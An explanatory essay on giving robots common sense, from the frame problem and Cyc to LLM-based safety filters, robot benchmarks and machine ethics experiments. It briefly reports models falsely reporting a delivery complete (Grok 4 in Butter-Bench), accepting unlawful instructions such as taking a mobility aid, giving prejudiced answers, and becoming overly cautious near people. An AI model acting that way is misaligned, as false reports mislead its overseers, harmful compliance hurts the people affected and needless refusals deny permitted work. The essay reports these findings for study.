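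An early shortcut was to assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. In the 1984 philosophical essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett points out that this misses side effects. If the description of carrying a plate to the table mentions only the plate, the program will conclude that the turkey on it is still in the kitchen.

### One formula for each fluent

Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gave a solution that organises the knowledge by fluent instead of by action. For each fluent F, the designer writes a successor-state axiom:

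F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way an action can make it false. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The fluent is true after an action exactly if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false. For holding the parcel, this becomes

Holding(do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickUp ∨ (Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ putDown)

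If the action is opening the door, it is neither pickUp nor putDown, and the formula reduces to

Holding(do(openDoor, s)) ↔ Holding(s)

This is the frame axiom that the designer would otherwise have written separately. In the small example, five successor-state axioms therefore replace all 16 frame axioms and the rules for what changes. In the large example, 1,000 formulas replace 100,000. The method also needs a statement that actions with different names are different, and a list of the conditions under which each action is possible.

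Reiter calls his solution simple "(sometimes)" in the paper's subtitle. The solution assumes that the designer has listed every way each fluent can change. If the designer forgot that the robot can move the parcel by pushing a trolley, the axiom for the parcel's floor implies that the parcel stays behind when the robot pushes the trolley to another floor. The robot then draws a false conclusion about the parcel, whereas without any axiom it would have drawn none.

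The same thing happens if a colleague walks off with the parcel. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides that the basic situation calculus can't express hidden actions by others, two actions at once, how long an action takes, or continuous movement. Researchers have since extended it to cover all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. But *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, which develops a related approach, suggests that the ultimate limit may be the lack of a uniform way to decide who can affect what, and logic can't supply that knowledge.

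### Conditions that nobody listed

Reiter's axioms specify what stays the same if an action succeeds. The qualification problem is that an action's success depends on more conditions than anyone can list. The rule for riding the lift has one condition, that the lift works, but the ride also fails if the robot's battery is flat, a wheel sticks in the gap at the door, or someone holds the lift on the second floor.

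Dennett retells McCarthy's illustration of the problem, which uses an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowing boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If the questioner excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. No finite list of exclusions could rule out every such proposal and objection, yet most people understand the puzzle at once.

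### Conclusions that a machine can withdraw

People assume that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Classical logic doesn't allow this kind of revision because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. If a robot has deduced that it will reach the third floor, learning that the lift is broken can add a contradiction but can't cancel the deduction.

Default reasoning lets a conclusion be withdrawn. In the version McCarthy called circumscription, the rule for the lift could be

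¬Abnormal(s) → RobotOn(f, do(ride(f), s))

The robot also assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If it has no information about a problem, it concludes that the ride will work. If it learns that the lift is broken, and another rule counts a broken lift as abnormal, it can no longer draw that conclusion. Designers can add exceptions without rewriting the original rule, but they have to think of each one, and the robot has to find out that it applies. Two defaults can also conflict, as Waymo's rules about school buses and priority vehicles did, and then someone has to rank them.

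In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that default reasoning does not solve the frame problem as easily as it had also seemed to. The proposed solution was a single default, that fluents stay the same unless there is evidence of a change. It fails in a simple story, now called the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man named Fred. Besides the default, the only rule is that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him.

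Everyone concludes that Fred dies. In that version of events, the gun stays loaded during the wait and one fluent changes against the default, when Fred stops being alive. In another version, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also one change against the default, and Fred survives. A program that only minimizes such changes has no basis for choosing between the two versions, so it can't conclude that Fred is dead.

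One kind of repair has the program choose the version of events in which changes happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded and Fred dies, but the same rule gives strange answers about the past. If a car was in its parking space on Monday and has gone by Wednesday, the program concludes that it disappeared just before anyone looked.

A better repair is to assume that a fluent changes only if some action causes the change. Waiting doesn't cause a gun to unload, so this rules out the unwanted version of the story. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed causality axioms for this problem, and McCarthy included them in an appendix to *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Reiter's axioms give the same result without defaults, because waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun. Both repairs add knowledge about what causes what, which a person reading the story already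 has.

### Knowing what matters

Even a robot with all the right axioms might spend too long reasoning from them. Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 hasn't deduced that it will come along. The designers build a second robot to deduce all the consequences of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing the thousands it should ignore when its bomb goes off.

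Dennett calls this whole difficulty the frame problem, though he acknowledges that McCarthy and Hayes meant something narrower. Reiter's axioms would help R1 if they included the fact that a wagon carries its load, but they wouldn't help the third robot, which has to ignore most of what it knows without first checking whether each item can be ignored.

Better probabilities don't solve the problem either. Dennett supposes that his second robot has perfect empirical knowledge of the odds. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the door opening outwards, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon as it moves. The robot still has to find the one number that matters among all the others, so it could be blown up as easily as a badly calibrated robot.

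What counts as relevant also depends on the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the task would need further rules about which features of the scene are relevant, and so on without end. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, called this difficulty of knowing when to stop thinking "Hamlet's problem".

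A practical reply is that people also overlook things, so a machine needs only a rough cut-off for which facts to consider, one that works most of the time. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where to put the cut-off. His objection matters a great deal for a theory of the mind, but less for a robot in a closed warehouse, where engineers can work out in advance which few facts affect its movements. A city street is closer to the case that worried Fodor, because almost anything there can become relevant, from a ball rolling between parked cars to a policeman's raised hand. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original technical problem.

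### Cyc

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give machines common sense by writing down everyday facts. He argued that programs built for one speciality failed outside it because they lacked everyday knowledge, and that people would have to enter a great deal of this knowledge by hand before a program could learn the rest by reading. His staff spent decades entering it, and the collection grew to millions of statements. Cyc divides these statements into contexts to keep them from contradicting one another, so a statement can be true in a novel without being true in the world.

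In his 1997 critique *CYC*, Copeland treated the project as the most severe test so far of the idea that a machine can hold knowledge as explicit statements. He reviewed how Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had handled the nature of substances, causality, the frame problem and reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and found their solutions disappointing.

Lenat and Guha had described Cyc as "mankind's first foray into large-scale ontological engineering". An engineer can defend it against some of this criticism, because a database may give useful answers about spilled coffee without a satisfactory theory of liquids. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge had similarly said, in the discussion of McCarthy's talk, that the test of such a program was whether it could be made to work, not whether it was logically consistent. By that test, Cyc's record is mixed. Companies and government agencies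 paid to use it, but it never became able to acquire general common sense by reading. Most of it is proprietary, so outsiders have had little opportunity to measure what it can do. Language models later learned much of the same everyday knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it by hand.

### A robot on the wrong floor

A robot that can't have all the facts may still be able to detect that some of its beliefs are false. Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria worked on this from July 2010 to December 2014, according to the university's project record, *FWF - ABRIAR - Belief Repair for Intelligent Autonomous Robots*. Their leader, Gerald Steinbauer, gave the example of a delivery robot that ends up on the fifth floor instead of the third. If it doesn't notice, it can't complete its delivery, however well it plans the rest.

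The robot has a background model of how it and its surroundings should work, including simple facts such as that an object can't be in two places at once. When an observation contradicts what the robot believes, a diagnosis program searches for the beliefs that could be wrong. The robot then plans actions to confirm or remove those beliefs.

A robot may believe it is on the third floor and then read the number 512 on a door. In its model, room 512 is on the fifth floor and the robot can't be on two floors at once, so at least one of its beliefs must be false. The lift may have stopped on the wrong floor, the camera may have misread the sign, or the building plan may be out of date. The robot could tell a wrong floor from a misread sign by going back to the lift and reading the floor number there. According to TU Graz, people do much the same when they lose track of which floor they are on.

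The robot made simple deliveries at the institute for several days and coped with tricks people played on it, according to scilog, the online magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, which paid for the work. The article gives no number of deliveries or tricks, so the trial shows the method can work but not how often. The researchers drew some of their everyday facts from freely available databases, but Steinbauer said the robot's knowledge was still inadequate for a complex environment. A difficult problem could also take hours or days to compute, which is far too long for a delivery robot, let alone a car.

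The method detects an error only if it leads to a contradiction. If the third and fifth floors look alike and the doors have no numbers, everything the robot observes fits its false belief about which floor it is on, and it delivers the parcel to the wrong office without detecting a problem. Even a legible door number won't expose the mistake if the background model lacks the rule that a room belongs to only one floor. There is also no contradiction when fog hides a lorry from a car's cameras.

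### Checking assumptions one by one

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) have a robot's designers write down the assumptions built into each of its programs. For each assumption, the designers add a small program, called an alignment checker, that tests it while the robot works. The robot uses the results to estimate whether it will finish its task in time.

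In one experiment, a simulated robot had to find its charger in a maze using an overhead camera. Its mapping program assumed that the robot was blue, that the charger was red, and that nothing else had those colours. Its path planner assumed that nothing else in the maze moved, and its controller assumed that the wheels drove straight at the expected speed. Engineers may rely on assumptions like these for years without stating them.

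The method smooths each checker's result to reduce noise:

fₜ = 0.3 × fₜ₋₁ + 0.7 × vₜ

Here vₜ is the checker's latest result and fₜ is its smoothed value. If a result falls from 1 to 0, the smoothed value drops to 0.3 at the next step and 0.09 at the one after, so a sudden failure shows up quickly. The robot then looks for past runs in which the checkers gave similar values, and estimates

total time = t + C × η

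where t is the time already spent, C is the remaining time the planner expects if every assumption holds, and η is how many times longer than planned the rest of a similar past run took.

For example, a robot might have spent 40 seconds on a task, with another 60 planned and a limit of 150. Three similar past runs might have η values of 1.5, 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 based on how similar they are. The predicted totals are 130, 160 and 220 seconds. Only the first is within the limit, so the robot estimates a 50% chance of success. It could report this to a person before it fails, which is more useful than a confidence score for a single label.

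Cao and colleagues also applied the method to a second simulated maze and to a real robot arm that arranged coloured blocks, and they report accurate predictions overall. In the navigation experiment, they made the camera image noisy or distorted and altered the wheels' speed and direction. These disturbances all violated assumptions on the designers' list, so they don't show how the method copes when a violated assumption isn't on the list. The list also included the assumption that the camera was in its expected position, but the experiments had no checker for it.

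The researchers acknowledge that designers can easily miss an assumption, so they added progress checkers, which measure results such as average speed and the share of the distance covered. If someone knocks the camera out of position and the robot starts to wander, these checkers can detect its slower progress even though no alignment checker tests for that fault. The robot may then predict failure but be unable to identify the cause.

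Progress checkers can detect that an unlisted assumption has failed only if the failure slows the robot down. A robotaxi that drives past a school bus while children are boarding still makes normal progress towards its destination, so a progress checker would miss the error. To catch it, someone would have to write down that a clear lane isn't always safe to enter, and then write a checker that detects when it isn't.

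## Language models as a source of common sense for robots

An engineer who writes a checker for unsafe empty space has to think of the danger first. A neural network trained on text and images can supply some of that knowledge without anyone listing it, whereas Cyc's staff entered facts of this kind by hand. A language model predicts text better if it has learned that people slip on wet floors and that a yellow sign often stands beside one. It can then answer questions about combinations that probably never appeared in its training data, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. However, nobody can look up which facts a language model has learned, or be sure that it will use one when it matters.

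By 2025 the best models could name the likely injury in a written scene more than 90% of the time. They did considerably worse when they had to find the danger in a video or work within the limits of a robot's body. Researchers disagree about how much the written answers reveal about what a robot will do.

### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

The oldest of the three arrangements lets a language model choose among skills that the robot already has. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, credit a 2022 paper by Ahn and colleagues, which introduced a system called SayCan, with matching a language model's plans to a robot's actual abilities. SayCan multiplies two numbers for each skill:

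score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current scene)

The language model estimates how useful each action would be, and a network trained on the robot's own attempts estimates how likely the action is to succeed. The robot multiplies the two numbers and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose someone has spilled a drink. With invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.5 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is in view, for a score of 0.05. "Find a sponge" might get 0.4 and 0.9, for a score of 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Neither number measures danger, so if a robot is told to heat food in a metal bowl, putting the bowl in the microwave could score high on both.

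Current systems have kept this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, in which one model plans the steps and tracks progress while another moves the robot. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) adds a fixed check to a similar design. The software lets the language model mark a task as done only immediately after a new observation of the scene, but the model still determines whether the scene shows a finished task.

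In the second arrangement, a vision-language model examines the camera images and reports what matters in them, and conventional software acts on the report. In the third, a vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements without an intermediate report. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work. According to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), the VLA predicts a short sequence of movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the VLA then predicts again from new images. The VLA's knowledge of hot stoves may influence the movements, but it produces no written statement about the stove that an engineer could check.

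### From a camera image to a forbidden area

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, present CORE, a safety filter of the second kind for mobile robots. It needs no map or list of local hazards. A vision-language model receives the camera image and a prompt that describes general categories, such as objects that make their surroundings dangerous and objects arranged to signal "do not enter". The prompt doesn't mention wet floor signs or traffic cones. The model writes a brief justification and then describes safe and unsafe areas with four operators.

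| Operator | Area it selects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface | The floor is safe, but the grass beside a pavement is not |
| NEAR | A solid object | A table is unsafe to drive into |
| AROUND | An object and a margin around it | The area around a wet floor sign is unsafe |
| BETWEEN | The space enclosed by a group of objects | The gaps in a line of cones are unsafe |

A second network finds the named objects in the image, and the software marks the pixels that each operator selects. It subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses depth measurements to place the result on a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells. Each cell collects votes from successive images:

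P(safe) = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

A cell with 30 safe points and 50 unsafe ones gets 0.375. The threshold is 0.5, so the robot must stay out.

AROUND extends an object's outline by about 25 pixels on each side, regardless of the object's distance. For the camera on the researchers' real robot, this margin equals about 32 centimetres for a sign 7 metres away and 14 centimetres for one 3 metres away. The model determines that a forklift needs a margin, but the size of the margin is fixed in the code.

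The last step is a control barrier function, a formula that keeps a robot inside a permitted area. Let h be the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area. CORE requires

dh/dt ≥ −0.25 h

so the robot may approach the edge at no more than a quarter of the remaining distance per second. At 1.2 metres that allows 0.3 metres per second, and at 0.4 metres only 0.1. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, CORE picks the one closest to what the robot's ordinary controller wanted. A solution always exists, because the robot can stop.

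This rule gives the controller a formal limit, but only for areas on the grid. If the model fails to detect the sign, the grid has no edge there and the robot drives through the area.

### Allowing for hazards the model misses

Ravichandran and colleagues therefore also bound the chance that the robot enters an unsafe area it hasn't detected. On their test images, the vision-language model described the unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time. They assume 75% to be cautious. At its top speed of 0.35 metres per second the robot takes about 11 seconds to cover 4 metres, and at roughly 3 seconds per image it gets three looks on the way. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a hazard every time would be

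(1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 1.6%

The actual proof is more careful. Let r be the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe area. The quantity c / (r + ℓ), where c and ℓ are positive constants, rises as the robot gets closer and reaches c / ℓ on entry. The proof shows that if the robot looks often enough to keep the average of this quantity low, it will rarely reach that value:

E[c / (r + ℓ)] ≤ c(δ − γ) / ℓ implies P(robot ever enters an undetected unsafe area) ≤ δ

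Here δ is the total risk the user accepts, and γ is the part set aside for scenes where the model can't detect the hazard at all. The researchers obtain δ = 10% for their robot, so at least 90% of trips should be safe.

The weak point is γ, which the paper's main text assigns a third of the risk but the detailed calculation in the appendix sets to zero. The researchers concede there that this is not conservative. If the model misses a sign because of the sign's shape or the lighting, it will probably miss it again 3 seconds later. If all misses are of that kind, extra images don't help, and the guarantee drops to 75%. The timing is also optimistic. In the running system, the model took 4.4 seconds per image on average, which leaves time for two images instead of three. If misses were independent, the model would miss the sign in both images about 6% of the time, which is still below 10%.

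### How CORE performed

CORE was tested in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area. In half of the 60 trials, the ordinary controller steered the robot toward somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones or close to a working forklift. In the other half, its route was safe and the filter was supposed to leave it alone.

| Method | Unsafe trials handled correctly | Safe trials handled correctly |
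|---|---|---|
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| General rules written by a language model in advance | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The comparison with obstacle avoidance shows how much the added knowledge matters, because a robot that only avoids solid objects can drive between two cones without touching either. CORE did nearly as well as a version that was given the right rules beforehand. Its advantage is therefore greatest at sites nobody knows in advance. In a closed warehouse, a robot using rules written by a person could do as well without the 4-second delay.

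In laboratory tests on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, CORE correctly handled 86.6% of the safe trials and 86.6% of the unsafe trials. Most of the failures came from misdetecting or misplacing objects, not from the model's reasoning about danger. The 93.3% in simulation is 28 of 30 trials, which is consistent with the promised 90% but also with a true rate of 80%.

In one of five trials of a hospital task, the model missed a wet floor sign in plain view. It listed a rubbish bin and a table as obstacles and wrote that there were "no hazards or social entities". In the other four trials, it reported the sign and marked the area around it as unsafe. The model had evidently learned what such signs mean but did not use this information every time, and the software had no confidence score for the individual image that could have revealed the lapse.

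Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of model. On the same 100 images, the version of Gemma 3 that CORE uses described 85% of unsafe areas correctly, a smaller version 67%, and the larger of two Llava models 56%. When the researchers removed the written justification from Gemma's output, its accuracy on safe areas fell from 91% to 61%.

CORE suits slow robots. A car at 50 km/h would cover about 60 metres while the model examined one image.

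### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Researchers can also turn a model's knowledge into rules that people can read. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place before every request to the model. The researchers also built ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises instructions a person would consider undesirable.

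Many of the test items began as photographs of ordinary homes and offices. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made it. The vision-language model then wrote contexts and instructions for the new picture. An instruction such as "Grasp the chainsaw" may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Other items came from US hospital reports of injuries. People voted on the correct answers for about half of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set.

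The same process produced rules such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A language model then generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated this until it found no more cases. For instance, a rule against injuring people would forbid life-saving surgery until it was amended to require the robot to minimise harm instead.

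Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with the human answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written constitutions or no constitution, but still disagreed with about one human answer in six. The amending procedure also runs into the qualification problem, because it stops when the model generates no further exceptions, even though others may remain.

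Sermanet and colleagues argue for giving models rules that were themselves extracted from a model, because small, fast models may lack the knowledge and because people can inspect and edit written rules. A hospital and a factory can also have different rules about working near people. These are good reasons, but they don't guarantee that the model will apply a rule to the scene in front of it. The test was also written largely by Gemini models, so it isn't an independent check on Gemini. The researchers acknowledged possible bias in the generated items and collected a smaller set by hand. The instructions in that set, such as "place finger under this", can't be judged without the picture.

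### A harder version with video and robot limits

The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts. Jindal and colleagues wrote 319 text scenarios from hospital reports, generated 287 short videos of scenes that may turn dangerous, and paired 164 generated images with a physical limit of the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". Five people rated each scenario and video, and the researchers removed those on which the raters disagreed too much. This filtering makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes the ambiguous cases in which a robot would most need good judgement.

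In tests of leading models of September 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. Even the best model correctly judged an action's effect on safety only 74% of the time, and the severity of the remaining danger 66% of the time.

Video lowered the scores further. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop. When asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a child running at 3 metres per second to cover more than 2 metres.

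In the third part, models had to point to objects that the robot could handle within its stated limits. They pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning generally reduced the errors. After training on only 200 further examples, a robotics model broke the limits less often than any of the general models. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of suitable training, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

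Newer models probably score differently. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report significant gains for Google's planning model in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They also found that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain, as KnowNo does. All of these tests come from Google, which develops the model.

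### Passing the butter

An office robot must also cope with people who have left their desks and with its own clumsiness. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs and asked them to deliver butter. The robot had no arms, and conventional software handled obstacle avoidance and path planning, so the model only chose high-level actions such as taking a photo, driving to a point on the map or sending a message. Each of six models tried each task five times. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks in advance controlled the same robot through a web page.

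| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |
| Average of the best single model | 40% | 95% |

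Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average. Google had trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically for robots, but that training didn't help here, and the model averaged only 27%. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived and drove back to its charger six seconds later. A person would know that a delivery isn't finished while the butter is still on the tray, even if nobody has written this down.

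The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the models isn't reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11. The scoring was also strict. Claude correctly identified the bag likely to hold the butter, tried to get a better view, lost track of its position and stopped. This counted as a failure even though checking was reasonable. All six models are now old, and no rerun with models from 2026 appears to have been published, so Gemini's 40% success rate should not be taken as the current limit.

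During testing, a model drove the robot down a staircase because the researchers had not told it that the robot had wheels. After they added that fact, the models began to avoid stairs. In another case, a model recognised that some stairs were dangerous and tried to move closer to photograph them as a warning, but it misjudged the movement and drove the robot over the edge.

### Prejudice and unlawful instructions

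Language models learn prejudices as well as everyday knowledge from text. Earlier research found that one robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) extended such tests to language models and to tasks a household or rescue robot might do, such as choosing a facial expression or deciding how close to stand to someone. The models' answers varied with the identity of the person described. For example, they labelled "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "able-bodied" people.

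The study also gave models harmful instructions in free text, and they accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including taking away a person's mobility aid. A filter that checks for collisions or excessive force would not stop a robot from taking a wheelchair from someone who needs it, because moving the wheelchair is physically harmless. The same action may be helpful if the owner has asked for it.

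These models were from 2024 and answered in text without moving a robot. The results show that a language model could fail to stop a harmful plan, but not how often a complete robot with other safeguards would carry it out.

### Whether a robot can tell that it is about to fail

With a VLA, engineers have no written plan to inspect before the robot moves, so a warning of failure matters more. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) measures calibration over whole tasks instead of single labels. It found that VLAs were miscalibrated and that their confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress. Pausing partway through a task to decide whether to continue may therefore work better than deciding at the start, provided that nothing irreversible has happened yet.

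The study offers two lightweight ways to correct a VLA's confidence. The first is to reword the instruction several times and average the confidences. If "put the cup on the shelf" gives 0.9 but two rewordings give 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.67, which is lower than the original because the model's confidence depends on the wording. The second is to recalibrate each part of the movement separately, because a VLA can be overconfident about the gripper, for example, but not about the arm.

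Other researchers train a separate detector to predict failures. *SAFE* (2025) computes a single score for how likely failure is from the VLA's internal activations. It learns from recordings of both successful and failed attempts, and uses conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold. But collecting failures can be expensive and unsafe, as *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out, and the recorded failures may not resemble those in a new setting. That paper instead makes small changes to the VLA's parameters and measures how much the resulting movements differ, much like comparing the outputs of models in an ensemble.

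*VLA-FAIL* also works without recorded failures. It combines two signals. One compares overlapping predictions. If the VLA predicts at one moment that the hand will go left and shortly afterwards that it will go right, something may be wrong. The other measures how unusual the VLA's internal numbers are:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of numbers in the network's last layer, μ is their average in the training data for the task, and Σ describes how much they normally vary together. Along a single direction, the measure is the difference from the average divided by the usual spread. A difference of 2 therefore counts as 4 where the spread is 0.5 and as 0.5 where the spread is 4. This second signal can catch a robot that consistently pursues the wrong movement.

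*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how well such detectors work on unfamiliar tasks. Its detector, trained on the part of each recording just before the failure, caught up to 30% more failures early than the best earlier learned method with the same rate of false alarms. The detector also comes with stated limits on how often it misses a failure or raises a false alarm. On new tasks those limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. Even the best result therefore left the limits wrong in about one run in seven, and the results for other methods suggest that statistical guarantees may be very unreliable when new cases don't resemble the old ones.

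The planning model that supervises a VLA can also monitor the task for problems. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. That was better than competing models, but it is a rough measure of progress.

All these detectors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether the task is safe. If the task is to put a soft toy on a hot stove, a robot that can do this reliably should have high confidence, even though the result is dangerous.

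### From right answers to safe actions

The argument for question-and-answer tests is that a robot can't avoid a danger it can't recognise. CORE's experiments support this argument. On the real robot, obstacle avoidance alone prevented none of the unsafe movements, while adding a model's answers about the scene prevented 86.6%. In simulation, CORE did better than its accuracy on single images would suggest, because it could look several times before reaching the hazard. When a controller reliably enforces the answers, better answers should make the robot safer. Tests with text and generated images also let researchers examine scenes that would be unethical to stage with a robot, such as a child with a pill in his mouth.

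However, a written question already identifies much of what is relevant. One ASIMOV-2.0 scenario states that a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot in the same living room would receive an image with a child, a sofa, toys and perhaps a small white dot. It would have to find the relevant detail itself, which Dennett's robots failed to do. The drop in performance from text to video is consistent with this explanation, and so is the wet floor sign that CORE's model overlooked.

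A robot can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it, as the fall down the stairs in Butter-Bench showed. It also has to choose an action that reduces the danger and carry it out accurately and in time, and the errors in these steps add up.

More recent tests of whole systems also found large failures. *LEASH* (2026) evaluated six models in control of robots and measured harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. The spread suggests that the choice of model matters greatly. Safety benchmarks deliberately collect hazards, so these rates do not represent a typical home, where even the lowest would be unacceptable. Some models also became overly cautious on physical robots when people were present. Asking whether a scene is dangerous does not penalise a robot that stops whenever someone walks by, so a test of safe behaviour has to include safe situations, as CORE's did.

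*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no benchmark that measures how long a real robot takes to complete its response after a hazard appears. The benchmarks it lists test safety responses in simulation or test whether a model can identify the right moment in a video. *ARC* (2026) adds that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour and doesn't certify a particular robot for a particular site, where the floor, the load and the people may differ from those in the test.

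Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports significant gains on safety benchmarks but still tells users not to rely on Google's robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transportation, where a wrong answer could kill someone. Companies write such terms partly to limit their liability, so the warning isn't proof that the model would fail in those settings.

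## Robots programmed to act ethically

A robot that recognises a danger may still have to choose whom to protect, or whether to override people's wishes for their own good. Researchers in machine ethics try to program such choices explicitly or have software learn them from human judgements. They have tested only a few physical robots, in very simple situations. One reliably kept a stand-in for a human out of danger, but when two were in danger at once, it often saved neither.

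### A robot that simulates its next move

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, in which a 60-centimetre square counted as a hole. Robot H stood in for a person. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but H turned away from obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way.

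A had an ordinary controller and an added program called a consequence engine. Every half second, this program simulated about 30 possible moves by A and predicted where A and H would be ten seconds later, assuming H kept going straight. It then rated the danger to A and to H for each move. In the researchers' worked example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.

| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
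|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A picks the move with the least danger to the human, which here means going right and risking a collision. If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks a move that is safe for itself. The rule gives the human strict priority. If a collision scored 6 for each of them, going right would have a total danger of 12, compared with 10 for standing still, but A would still go right because the danger to the human would be 6 instead of 10.

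The physical robots used a smoother version of this scoring. Points that A could move to scored higher the closer they were to A's goal, and when another robot was in danger, the program added a stronger pull towards that robot. When only H was in danger, A saved it in every run. The experiment left out most of the perception problem, because an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions and the researchers had programmed in the hole's location.

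### Two in danger at once

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved only one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014).

Winfield said A had enough time to save one robot, but the videos showed it starting towards one, detecting that the other was also in danger, and turning round. The consequence engine started afresh every half second, with no memory of its previous choice. When the two robots' scores were nearly equal, a slight change in position could reverse the ranking. In the successful runs, small differences in how the robots started had usually made one danger appear before the other.

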